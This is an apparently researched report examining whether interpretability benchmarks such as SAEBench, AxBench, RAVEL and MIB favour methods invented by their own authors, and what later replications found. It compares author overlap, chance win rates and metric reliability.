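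Karvonen and colleagues do not combine their metrics into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary, but counting wins has the same problem. "5 out of 8" gives every metric equal weight. Four of the eight (RAVEL, unlearning, SCR and TPP) measure whether separate concepts have separate latents, whereas reconstruction and interpretability get one each. If the metrics are grouped by the four abilities that SAEBench sets out to measure, Matryoshka SAEs lead on two, concept detection and disentanglement, which is still a good result but not a majority.

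### Who invented the seven designs

The table below lists the people who proposed each design, with those who also wrote SAEBench in bold. The ranks are for reconstruction at an L0 below 100.

| Design | Main idea | Authors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest activations across a whole batch | Bussmann, Leask, **Nanda** | 1 |
| TopK | keeps a fixed number of activations for each token | Gao, Dupré la Tour, Tillman, Goh, Troll, Radford, Sutskever, Leike, Wu | 2 |
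| JumpReLU | learns a separate activation threshold for each latent | Rajamanoharan, Lieberum, Sonnerat, **Conmy**, Varma, Kramár, **Nanda** | 3 |
| Gated | decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly | Rajamanoharan, **Conmy**, Smith, Lieberum, Varma, Kramár, Shah, **Nanda** | 4 |
| Matryoshka | nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones | Bussmann, Leask, **Nanda** (first post); Bussmann, Nabeshima, **Karvonen**, **Nanda** (paper) | 5 |
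| P-annealing | changes the sparsity penalty during training | **Karvonen**, Wright, **Rager**, Angell, Brinkmann, Smith, Verdun, Bau, **Marks** | 6 |
| ReLU | the basic SAE with a sparsity penalty | Anthropic's interpretability team | 7 |

Five of the seven designs share an author with SAEBench, so the chance share is 5/7, or 71%. Nanda helped invent four of them. The reference for the ReLU design lists only a team at Anthropic, where the SAEBench author Samuel Marks works. Counting that design too would raise the chance share to 86%, but it would stretch the definition of an author's own method.

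Because a design picked at random would be so likely to have a SAEBench author among its inventors, the success of one particular design is more informative than its authorship. If all seven designs were equally good and the metrics were independent, the probability that one of them would lead on at least five of the eight metrics would be only 1.6%. The metrics are correlated, which makes such a result more likely, but the size of the absorption gap also makes luck a poor explanation. Either Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better, or the benchmark favours them specifically.

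The results don't fit well with general favouritism towards the authors' designs. Karvonen's P-annealing came second to last on reconstruction at low L0 and trailed most of the others at medium L0. It beat Gated SAEs on absorption, but Karvonen and colleagues don't promote it on that basis. This is only weak evidence of neutrality, because by the time the SAEBench paper appeared, Karvonen also had a stake in a newer and more successful design.

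### Which came first, the metrics or the method

The order of events rules out the simplest form of bias, in which authors finish a method and then invent metrics that it will win:

- **September 2024:** Chanin and his co-authors, who include the SAEBench author Joseph Bloom, describe feature absorption and a way to measure it.
- **November 2024:** Karvonen, Rager, Marks and Nanda publish a paper on SCR and TPP.
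- **10 December 2024:** The SAEBench authors release a beta version. It includes sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP, but no Matryoshka SAEs.
- **Mid-December 2024:** Noa Nabeshima publishes a Matryoshka SAE.
- **19 December 2024:** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, present the same idea, which they developed independently.
- **March 2025:** The SAEBench and Matryoshka papers appear. SAEBench now includes Matryoshka SAEs and results for RAVEL, and Nabeshima and Karvonen have joined the Matryoshka paper. Both papers later appear at the same conference.

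The publication dates don't show when work on each project began. Nanda supervised both, so he may have known about the Matryoshka idea while the benchmark was still being developed. In their December post, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda thank Karvonen for discussions about Matryoshka SAEs and for help running SAEBench. In practice, the two projects were almost as closely linked as if one paper had introduced both the benchmark and the method.

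According to the SAEBench paper's contribution statement, Karvonen, Rager, Nanda and Marks designed the suite and chose the evaluations. Each of them had at least one design of their own among the seven compared, and Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote the Matryoshka paper. Karvonen and Rager also trained the SAEs and wrote the code for RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin and Demian Till, who wrote the code for the absorption metric, had not invented any of the designs, though Chanin had an interest in showing that absorption was a serious problem.

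SAEBench changed its absorption metric after the beta. The original version counted absorption only when another latent passed certain thresholds, while the later one also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing direction. According to the paper, manual inspection had revealed cases that the old metric missed. The change can't have created the Matryoshka advantage, because Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had already measured absorption rates of about 0.03 for Matryoshka SAEs and up to 0.29 for the unnested design in December, when only the beta was available.

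In the beta, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. In the second release, after Karvonen and colleagues adopted an improved training recipe from Anthropic, ReLU SAEs had the most. They attribute the first result to the many latents in their old ReLU SAEs that never activated. The reversal removed a possible competitor on a metric that Matryoshka SAEs went on to win, but it came from training that competitor better, and Karvonen and colleagues pointed it out themselves. It is more worrying as a sign of how much a ranking on this metric can depend on training details.

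Since the metrics came first, Bussmann and colleagues could also fit the method to them, and to some extent they did. They compared versions of the Matryoshka SAE on SAEBench metrics, using the same model and layer as in the final comparison, and chose fixed dictionary sizes over random ones because the fixed sizes scored slightly better. They also kept equal weights for the five error terms after a version with unequal weights did worse on absorption and SCR. The other designs didn't get comparable tuning for these metrics.

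This is the trial and error on test data that Boulesteix and her co-authors warned about, but it probably explains little of the result. The December version already had fixed sizes, equal weights and most of the absorption advantage. Bussmann and colleagues also weren't tuning only for absorption, the metric they cared about most. They rejected a version with ten nested dictionaries that did slightly better on absorption because it did much worse on reconstruction and interpretability.

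### Real progress or a shared view of what matters

One explanation is that SAEBench's metrics and the Matryoshka design reflect the same sincere belief about what is wrong with SAEs. A design that gives up some reconstruction accuracy to keep concepts separate was bound to look better on those metrics than on the older measures. A group that cared mainly about reconstruction could have built a benchmark that ranked BatchTopK first among the same SAEs.

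The competing explanation is that absorption is a real fault and Matryoshka SAEs deserve credit for reducing it. Nabeshima's work supports this. Working outside the SAEBench team, Nabeshima independently arrived at the same remedy and tested it on a toy problem and a small language model instead of SAEBench. In a later version of the toy problem, the researchers planted a known hierarchy of concepts in artificial data. The ordinary SAE's general latents switched off when a more specific concept was present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the hierarchy. Like SAEBench's first-letter test, this result shows that the method removes absorption where it is known to occur, but not how often absorption matters to people who use SAEs.

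A test on chess gives some reason for caution. Bussmann and colleagues evaluated Matryoshka SAEs on a model trained only on chess games, using two metrics from the P-annealing paper that measure how well the latents capture the known positions of the pieces. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the four other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. The researchers put this result in an appendix because they were mainly interested in language models. They suggest that the chess model's small activation vectors explain the decline at high L0, but that doesn't explain why there was no advantage at low L0.

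Both explanations are probably partly right. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption is strong, and the RAVEL result suggests a wider benefit. But the authors' views about SAEs largely determined how much that benefit counted. In December, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda called the design a promising direction that needed further experiments, and reported no improvement on sparse probing. In March, Bussmann and colleagues called it "a superior alternative for practical tasks". They had tested more SAEs by then, with larger dictionaries and a wider range of L0, but most of the new evidence came from SAEBench.

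## How often the authors' own method wins across interpretability benchmarks

Prompting beat the authors' own methods in AxBench, while one of the SAEBench authors' designs led on five of eight metrics. A search of the preprint literature found no published count across many benchmarks to show which result is more typical, so the count below was compiled for this report directly from the benchmark papers. Nobody has checked it independently.

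### What the count includes

The count covers eight well-known papers, including AxBench and SAEBench, that each present a benchmark for interpretability methods and rank at least three methods. They are not a systematic sample. All eight turned out to include at least one method from the benchmark's own authors, so there is no neutral benchmark to compare them with.

Versions of a method that differ only in a setting count as one method. Random controls, such as a randomly chosen direction, don't count as methods because nobody expects them to win. Leaving them out makes the chance shares slightly larger.

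*Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) warns that one method is unlikely to win on every criterion. The count therefore has three groups: outright wins, where a paper's own method comes first on every overall measure in the paper; partial wins, where it comes first on only the headline measure or on most of the metrics; and ties and split results.

### RAVEL, where the authors' methods took the top three places

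*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether a method can change one fact without affecting others, which SAEBench later adapted. The researchers give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of its activations that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". They also make this replacement for the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving the others alone.

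The main methods differ in which part of the activations they replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a few directions in the activation space and swaps the activations along them. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which individual neurons to swap. Geiger, Wu and Potts, three of RAVEL's five authors, had helped invent DAS. In RAVEL they and their co-authors also introduced "multi-task" versions of both methods, MDAS and MDBM. These are the scores on new entities and on new prompts:

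| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) | Authors' own method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | yes, from the same paper |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | yes, from an earlier paper |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | yes, from the same paper |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | no |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | no |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | no |
| Replacing the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | no |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | no |

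If all eight methods were equally good, the paper's own three methods would take the top three places by chance only once in 56 times. But the methods were trained very differently. DAS and DBM train on the first half of the score, since their loss falls when a swap changes the target fact. MDAS and MDBM add a second term that falls when the other facts stay the same, so their loss is close to a trainable version of the whole score. The SAE and PCA learn their features without this information. A classifier then picks the features that best predict the fact, which may not be the ones that control it, as with SAE-A in AxBench. Huang and colleagues found it unsurprising that more supervision led to higher scores.

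The comparison between MDAS and MDBM is fairer, because the authors gave DBM, which they had not invented, the same upgrade as their own method. MDAS still won by 6.4 points on new entities and 11.7 on new prompts. This is better evidence than the gap between MDAS and the SAE for their main scientific claim, that models spread facts across many neurons.

### CausalGym, where a control task removed the lead

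Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with other methods on 29 grammar tasks. One task uses the sentence openings "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". Each method supplies a single direction. The researchers run the model on the first opening, replace its activation along that direction with the one from the second, and check whether the model now prefers "are". They measure the size of the effect as

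effect = log [ (*p*(is) / *p*(are)) × (*p\**(are) / *p\**(is)) ],

where *p* is the model's probability before the swap and *p\** the probability after it. If the model goes from finding "is" ten times as likely as "are" to the reverse, the effect is log 100, or about 4.6.

DAS, which Potts had co-invented, had the largest effect at all nine model sizes, and Arora and colleagues report in the abstract that it outperforms the other methods. However, DAS is the only one of these methods that trains on the model's output. Earlier work had shown that a variant of it could produce large effects even in a randomly initialised model, which has learned no grammar. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task with arbitrary answers. In the control for a gender task, for instance, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". A method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect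 on the control.

| Model size (parameters) | DAS effect | Linear probe effect | DAS selectivity | Linear probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

The linear probe was more selective than DAS at the six largest model sizes, and even difference-in-means was more selective at the three largest. Much of the apparent advantage of DAS therefore came from its ability to make a model produce almost any output.

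Arora and colleagues deserve credit for this result, because they adapted the control under which Potts's method lost its lead. For all but the three smallest models, they also trained the probe with two settings and reported the better one. Their introduction and results section explain the problem, but someone who reads only the abstract will learn that DAS won.

### MIB and its many authors

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes two separate comparisons. Its 23 authors come from a fairly small field, so they would have struggled to find established methods that none of them had worked on.

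The first comparison concerns circuits, meaning the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that are enough to perform a task. For a circuit *C* in a model *N*, the researchers compute

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model. They compute this for circuits of ten sizes, plot the results as a curve, and measure the area between the curve and 1. A smaller area is better. A second metric uses the area under the curve and rewards circuits that help performance.

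Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both metrics. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a linear approximation to estimate how much each connection matters, and improves the estimate with integrated gradients (IG), which takes several steps. Michael Hanna, who led the paper behind EAP-IG-inputs, is an author of MIB. Mueller, Belinkov and Bau, also MIB authors, co-wrote the paper behind a close variant, EAP-IG-activations. Four of the eight methods compared are the MIB authors' own, counting a version for whole components and activation patching, whose procedure comes partly from earlier papers by Belinkov and Mueller.

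EAP-IG-inputs won narrowly on MIB's first metric, where lower is better. It averaged 0.068 across eleven combinations of task and model, against 0.075 for plain EAP, which nobody on the MIB team had invented. Random circuits scored around 0.7. Plain EAP did best on the hardest task, a set of science questions. The researchers also tested the methods on a small model with a known circuit and scored them by AUROC for identifying the right connections. EAP-IG-activations came first with 0.81. The best version of plain EAP scored 0.78, and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71.

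The second comparison tests how well methods find the part of a model's activations that stores a particular variable. For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter. To test whether a method has found where the position is stored, the researchers swap that part of the activations between two questions and check whether the output changes as expected. DAS had the best average over layers in 19 of 20 combinations of task, model and variable. The exception was addition in Gemma-2-2B, where every method performed at chance level.

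Two of the five methods are the authors' own. Geiger co-invented DAS, and Bau and Prakash co-wrote one of the papers that MIB cites for masking. DAS looks less dominant if each method uses its best layer. DAS then came first alone in 11 of the 18 combinations with an accuracy score, tied in two and lost in five. In most of the losses, replacing the entire activation vector did as well as any other method, because the variable was the answer itself and there was nothing to separate it from.

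Mueller and colleagues present the result modestly. They say it is unsurprising that DAS came first, since it is the only method in the comparison that learns its features with supervision, and they treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods. They also say that the results increase their confidence in the field's progress, which may well be justified, though some of the methods that show this progress are their own.

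### Where the authors' method tied or lost

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates methods that describe in words what a neuron in an image model responds to. If the description is "submarine", an image generator makes pictures of submarines, and the researchers compare the neuron's response to these with its response to ordinary photographs. One metric, AUC, is the same measure as AxBench's AUROC and shows how well the neuron's response separates the generated pictures from the photographs. The other, mean activation difference (MAD), is the gap between the average responses to the two sets, divided by the spread of the responses to photographs.

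Kopf, Bykov and Höhne had previously proposed INVERT, one of the three methods in the main comparison. On AUC, INVERT beat its closest rival, CLIP-Dissect, on four image models, tied on one and lost on one. On MAD, it won on one and lost on five. Its one loss on AUC was large (0.73 against 0.95), so CLIP-Dissect has the higher average AUC, 0.89 against 0.88. Kopf and colleagues don't name a winner in the abstract, and they warn that AUC may favour INVERT because INVERT chooses its descriptions by maximising AUC.

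Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* from models whose circuits they knew in advance. They trained small transformers to carry out specified algorithms and penalised any influence from components outside the intended circuit. They tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these models and one more with a language task. Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the paper, had also co-invented one of the five methods, ACDC. ACDC clearly beat one version of an older method called subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), but was not statistically distinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients.

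Because the circuits were known, the authors had less freedom to decide what counted as a right answer, though they still chose the algorithms and the training procedure. They also used their own method, ACDC, in one of their checks that the artificial models behave like ordinary ones. ACDC therefore had a small role in validating the benchmark, but this didn't lead to a win.

The main comparison in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) includes no outside method. The team wrote over 2,000 functions with known behavior, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, and asked language models to work out what each function does. In the first setting, the model receives a fixed set of examples, as in MILAN, an earlier method by four of the same researchers. In the second, an "automated interpretability agent" chooses its own inputs. In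 the third, the agent starts with the examples.

All three settings are the authors' own, so one of them had to win, but it wasn't always the new agent. With GPT-4, the agent successfully described 56% of the concept-recognition functions, which respond to words from a topic such as road transport, compared with 89% for the MILAN setting. It did slightly better on factual relations, with 78% against 74%. The MILAN setting had an advantage because its examples included two words related to the concept, which the agent had to find by itself. When the agent started from those examples, it reached 89% on concepts and 92% on factual relations.

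Schwettmann and colleagues describe the agent's performance more favorably than their numbers support. In the introduction, they write that agents outperform non-interactive methods, and in the results they call MILAN's advantage a "small improvement", although it includes a rise from 56% to 89%. They also declare no competing interests, presumably meaning financial ones.

### Wins compared with the chance shares

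The table lists both MIB comparisons separately and carries over the steering result from AxBench.

| Benchmark | Year | Overlap | Own methods | Chance share | Best own method | Win announced in abstract? | Exception the authors state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | 2023 | same paper and shared authors | 3 of 3 | 100% | first, without outside rivals | no | new agent alone does worse on concepts |
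| RAVEL | 2024 | same paper and shared authors | 3 of 8 | 38% | first | yes | other models might favour other methods |
| CausalGym | 2024 | shared authors | 1 of 6 | 17% | first on effect, behind on selectivity at most sizes | yes | DAS is less selective in larger models |
| CoSy | 2024 | shared authors | 1 of 3 | 33% | ahead on AUC for most models, behind on MAD | no | AUC may favour INVERT |
| InterpBench | 2024 | shared authors | 1 of 5 | 20% | tied for first | no | EAP with integrated gradients is a strong rival |
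| MIB, circuits | 2025 | shared authors | 4 of 8 | 50% | first | names only the type of method | several methods remain competitive |
| MIB, variables | 2025 | shared authors | 2 of 5 | 40% | first | yes | only DAS learns features with supervision |
| AxBench, steering | 2025 | same paper and shared authors | 2 of 12 | 17% | second | no | prompting does better |
| SAEBench | 2025 | shared authors | 5 of 7 | 71% | first on five of eight metrics | yes | Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately |

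FIND can't tell us anything about the win rate, because an own method was certain to win. For the other eight comparisons, the number of wins to expect from luck alone is

0.38 + 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.17 + 0.71 = 2.86.

The authors' own methods won three comparisons outright (RAVEL and both parts of MIB), almost exactly the expected number. If leading on the headline measure or on most metrics also counts as a win, CausalGym and SAEBench bring the total to five. Counting the split result in CoSy and the tie in InterpBench as half a win each brings it to six, about twice the expected number.

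If the comparisons were independent and all methods equally good, there would be a 60% chance of at least three wins, a 10% chance of at least five, and a 2% chance of at least six. The last two figures make the result look more surprising than it is, because a looser definition of winning also makes lucky wins more common. The strict definition makes the result look less surprising than it is, because leading on every measure is harder than leading on one. Authors' own methods probably win more often than they would by chance, but eight comparisons aren't enough to say by how much.

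The comparisons aren't independent either, because a few overlapping groups have tested the same family of methods several times. DAS or its extension won in RAVEL, CausalGym and the second part of MIB, and each benchmark's team included at least one of the method's inventors. AxBench's first two authors, Wu and Arora, also worked on RAVEL and CausalGym respectively.

### Methods that train on the score

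The details of these cases are more informative than the number of wins. Several of the successful methods optimise something very close to the benchmark's score. MDAS trains on both halves of the RAVEL score, DAS trains on the kind of swap that CausalGym and MIB measure, and INVERT selects descriptions by AUC. The benchmark authors also chose what to score, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important".

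CausalGym and CoSy each report a second measure that their own method doesn't optimise, selectivity for DAS and MAD for INVERT. On that measure, each method lost most of its lead or fell behind. RAVEL reports no comparable measure, so it's unclear how much of MDAS's advantage would remain if the same ability were measured differently.

As with ReFT-r1 and Matryoshka SAEs, the close fit may reflect a sincere belief about what matters. Once a benchmark exists, outsiders can design methods that fit it similarly well. *LINE* (2026), for example, introduces a method that generates images of candidate concepts much as CoSy does. But a method that optimises the score directly, whoever invented it, has an advantage over one that learned its features for another purpose.

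### Bias, progress and unpublished losers

A high win rate could reflect either favouritism or real progress. Eight benchmarks chosen because they are well known aren't enough to tell which, especially when none of them is neutral. Well-known benchmarks may also be well known partly because a successful method appeared in them.

Comparing a method's results across several benchmarks is a better test. EAP with integrated gradients did well in MIB, which its inventors co-wrote, but it had already tied for first place in InterpBench, which they did not write. Two InterpBench authors, Gupta and Arcuschin, later joined the MIB team, so the teams overlap. Still, the earlier result makes it less likely that the method did well in MIB because of favourable treatment. DAS has no such outside test among these benchmarks.

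Leaving losing methods out of published papers can raise the win rate even if every comparison is fair. Suppose 20 teams each compare nine existing methods with a new one of their own, and all ten methods are equally good. About two of the new methods will come first. If half of the other 18 teams drop their method before publishing, 11 papers will include the team's own method and two will report that it won, a rate of 18% instead of 10%. If all 18 drop it, the rate will be 100%. Dropping a weak method needn't be dishonest, since a benchmark paper has limited space and few readers want details of a failed idea.

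The other benchmarks would then look neutral, although their authors had entered a method that lost. A comparison with benchmarks that contain none of their authors' own methods would therefore be misleading too. Genuinely neutral studies may also be harder to publish. Van Mechelen and colleagues advise journals to avoid bias against neutral comparisons of existing methods.

This filter applies mainly to methods that are new in the benchmark paper. DAS and INVERT were already published, so leaving them out would hide less, though authors can still choose which of their older methods to include. AxBench does report that its new method lost to a simpler one, and FIND reports the same for one of its two kinds of language task. But both new methods also had some success. ReFT-r1 beat the other single-direction methods in AxBench, and the agent in FIND did well once it had examples to start from.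 Inventors would have much less reason to report a new method that failed at everything.

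## What later papers found with AxBench and SAEBench

If a method leads a benchmark because of its authors' choices, the lead should shrink when other people run the comparison or change those choices. Statisticians have applied this reasoning to new methods for analysing biological data. A smaller lead doesn't prove bias, because the second team may run the method badly, and a winner that was partly lucky will usually do worse in the next comparison. A lead that persists proves little if the second team reuses the same tasks, labels and metrics. The most useful studies therefore change something that may have favoured the winner, which is mainly how SAE latents were chosen and labelled in AxBench, and the metrics and data in SAEBench.

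### Choosing better latents for the SAEs in AxBench

AxBench steered with the latent whose automatic label had supplied the concept or, in the SAE-A variant, with the latent that best detected it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, object that neither rule checks whether the latent affects what the model writes. They test this with an "output score":

1. Pass the latent's direction straight to the model's output layer and note the 20 tokens it promotes most.
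2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and activate the latent strongly.
3. Compute the score *P*(after) − *P*(before), with *P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*. Here *p* and *r* are the probability and rank of whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in Gemma-2-2B responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score close to zero. When the researchers amplified it, the model just repeated "school". A latent for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

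Arad and her co-authors then dropped all latents with an output score below 0.1 and ran the rest on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 | AxBench authors |
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 | Arad and colleagues |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | AxBench authors |
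| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 | AxBench authors |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | AxBench authors |

The filtered SAEs overtook ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Arad et al. report that the SAEs reached 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, the SAEs reached 86.7%.

Two problems with the comparison weaken this evidence against AxBench's verdict on SAEs. First, the SAE scores went up before the researchers applied any filter. At layer 31, this accounts for 0.247 of the total gain of 0.330. Arad and her co-authors suggest that they may have drawn different instructions or that the language model judge is unstable. Different instructions should mostly average out over 500 concepts, so a difference in the judge or in how the two teams applied the steering is more likely. Second, they copied ReFT-r1's score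 from AxBench instead of running the method again, so it would not have benefited if the judge was more generous in the second run.

The other problem is that each latent in this test belongs to one concept, so dropping a latent also drops its concept. The filtered SAEs are scored only on concepts they are likely to handle well, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how much dropping concepts can change an average. When the paper restricted AxBench to concepts that passed a stricter quality threshold, the average improvement from PCA steering rose from 96% to 119%. The paper attributes the rise to the loss of concepts that PCA had handled badly. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 on the same concepts as the filtered SAEs.

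Jørgensen and Hansen, who call their work a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench, changed both the labels and the latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched latents to tags. For example, a latent that is active throughout posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere gets the label "baseball". They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents with very low output scores, and tested the 50 best matches. They tuned this procedure on seven forums and one layer of Gemma-2-9B, leaving the other four forums and a second layer for a held-out test.

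On several forums, the SAEs scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. But LoRA was tested on AxBench's own concepts, and the new concepts seem to be easier, since prompting also did better on them. LoRA and ReFT-r1 might have done better on them too. The comparison with prompting is more reliable because Jørgensen and Hansen ran both methods on the same labels. Prompting was much better than the SAEs at getting the concept into the text when both used the old labels. The new labels closed most of that gap, but prompting still had the higher overall score.

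The two teams disagree about what went wrong in AxBench. Arad and her co-authors blame latents that don't influence the output. But when Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their procedure, the results got only slightly worse, so more of their gain came from matching latents to tags. Two other papers support the view that AxBench chose its latents badly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it, which fits the failure of SAE-A. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. On three models, this method beat both unselected SAEs and selection by output score.

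Each of these papers proposes its own way of choosing latents, so their authors all had a reason to want SAEs to do better than they did in AxBench. Their agreement is still informative because the papers changed different things. AxBench probably underestimated SAEs by a lot, but it's unclear whether well-chosen latents would match ReFT-r1 on a full set of concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen also criticise the judge. They found that several outputs that matched or nearly matched the label got a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher marks than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scores. There was no clear sign that the judge scored some steering methods more strictly than others. If it is equally strict with every method, the scores are lower but the ranking doesn't change, so this criticism casts more doubt on the exact scores than on which method won.

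### Steering methods that came after ReFT-r1

A few months after AxBench, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training objective called RePS. It trains the intervention to make the model prefer a response with the concept to one without it, rather than only making the response with the concept more likely. It also trains the reverse, for users who want to suppress a concept. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat the existing steering methods that, like ReFT-r1, train on the model's predicted text. It came much closer to the performance of prompting but didn't surpass it.

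Four of the five RePS authors had also written AxBench, so the same group was testing its own new method on its own benchmark. They clearly weren't protecting ReFT-r1, but they now had a stake in RePS and knew the benchmark better than anyone else. RePS did have an advantage over prompting when the aim was to suppress a concept, because it withstood adversarial prompts that defeated a suppressing prompt. AxBench's original steering test could not have shown this because it only measured how well methods added a concept.

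Other papers have used AxBench to promote new methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* ranks its own method first, and the ranking stayed the same under stricter requirements for fluency and instruction-following. The threshold for these requirements could not go above 1.7 out of 2, because beyond that no concept passed for every method and model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports scores at two of AxBench's four sites for a method that imitates the effect of a prompt.

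*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses only AxBench's scoring, which it applies to six levels of thinking from an educational taxonomy. The paper's new method came first on five levels, by 0.950 to 0.907 at "Understand" but only 1.399 to 1.389 at "Evaluate". The comparison uses a different set of rival methods, so it provides little evidence about AxBench's ranking.

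*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) raises the more basic objection that existing steering benchmarks, including AxBench, don't test whether a method stays reliable in one fixed configuration. AxBench picks a separate steering strength for every concept, which may not be possible in deployment. Prompting has no strength to pick, so requiring a fixed configuration would probably hurt ReFT-r1 and the other activation methods more and leave prompting in the lead.

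### Matryoshka SAEs on data with known concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, test SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 features that they chose themselves. Each feature *i* has a fixed direction *dᵢ*, and an activation is

*a* = Σ *cᵢdᵢ* + *b*,

where *cᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, or zero if it is off, and *b* is a constant vector. About 34 features are active at once. Since the vectors have only 768 entries, the directions overlap, as researchers believe they do in language models.

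Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 latents each and L0 values from 15 to 45. They repeated each run with five random seeds. Two scores measure how well an SAE recovered the true features:

- **Feature matching** pairs latents with true features one to one and averages how closely their directions agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.
- **Probing** uses each latent as a detector for the feature it fits best. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

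Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both but reconstructed the activations poorly, as they had in SAEBench. The result held when the researchers changed how often features were active and how strongly they were correlated. One exception was that the basic SAE was best at feature matching when the strength of each feature varied a lot.

This is better evidence than another win on SAEBench, because the right answers are known and neither author invented Matryoshka SAEs. But Chanin is an author of SAEBench and led the paper that named feature absorption. About two thirds of the artificial features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, a structure that encourages absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also did best when the researchers tried a deeper hierarchy, but data with no hierarchy would have been a harder test for them. The result shows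 that the design works if language models organise concepts in hierarchies like these, which many researchers think they do.

Matryoshka SAEs also got special treatment in training. SAE training often leaves latents that almost never activate, and an extra term in the loss is meant to revive them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the usual term worked poorly for Matryoshka SAEs, so they wrote one that treats each nested dictionary separately. They disclose this and show results with both versions. The new term helped most at low L0, so it probably doesn't explain the lead at higher L0. They also adjusted the settings of JumpReLU SAEs for the artificial data.

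Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88, but simple classifiers trained on the labelled activations averaged 0.974.

### Which of the five SAEBench wins still count

In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first. He found several faults:

- **Noise.** He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On TPP with 50 latents removed, the average was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart.
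- **Training.** With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.
- **Known answers.** On artificial data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 10 latents removed, SCR still agreed fairly well with the quality of feature matching (a rank correlation of 0.65). With 50 removed, the correlation was −0.31, and with 500 it was −0.64.

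Karvonen and colleagues had found similar differences between designs on SCR whether they removed 5 latents or 50. But if Chanin's artificial data are a good guide, SCR stops tracking quality somewhere within that range, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that the result is robust.

The metrics behind the other wins either did better in Chanin's audit or were left out of it. RAVEL's overall score hardly changed between seeds and was one of only seven measures, out of 34, that could tell similar Matryoshka SAEs apart. Chanin couldn't check it against known answers, because RAVEL needs a real language model. Sparse probing scores agreed well with the true quality of the SAEs. He left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one particular fault and isn't meant to measure overall quality.

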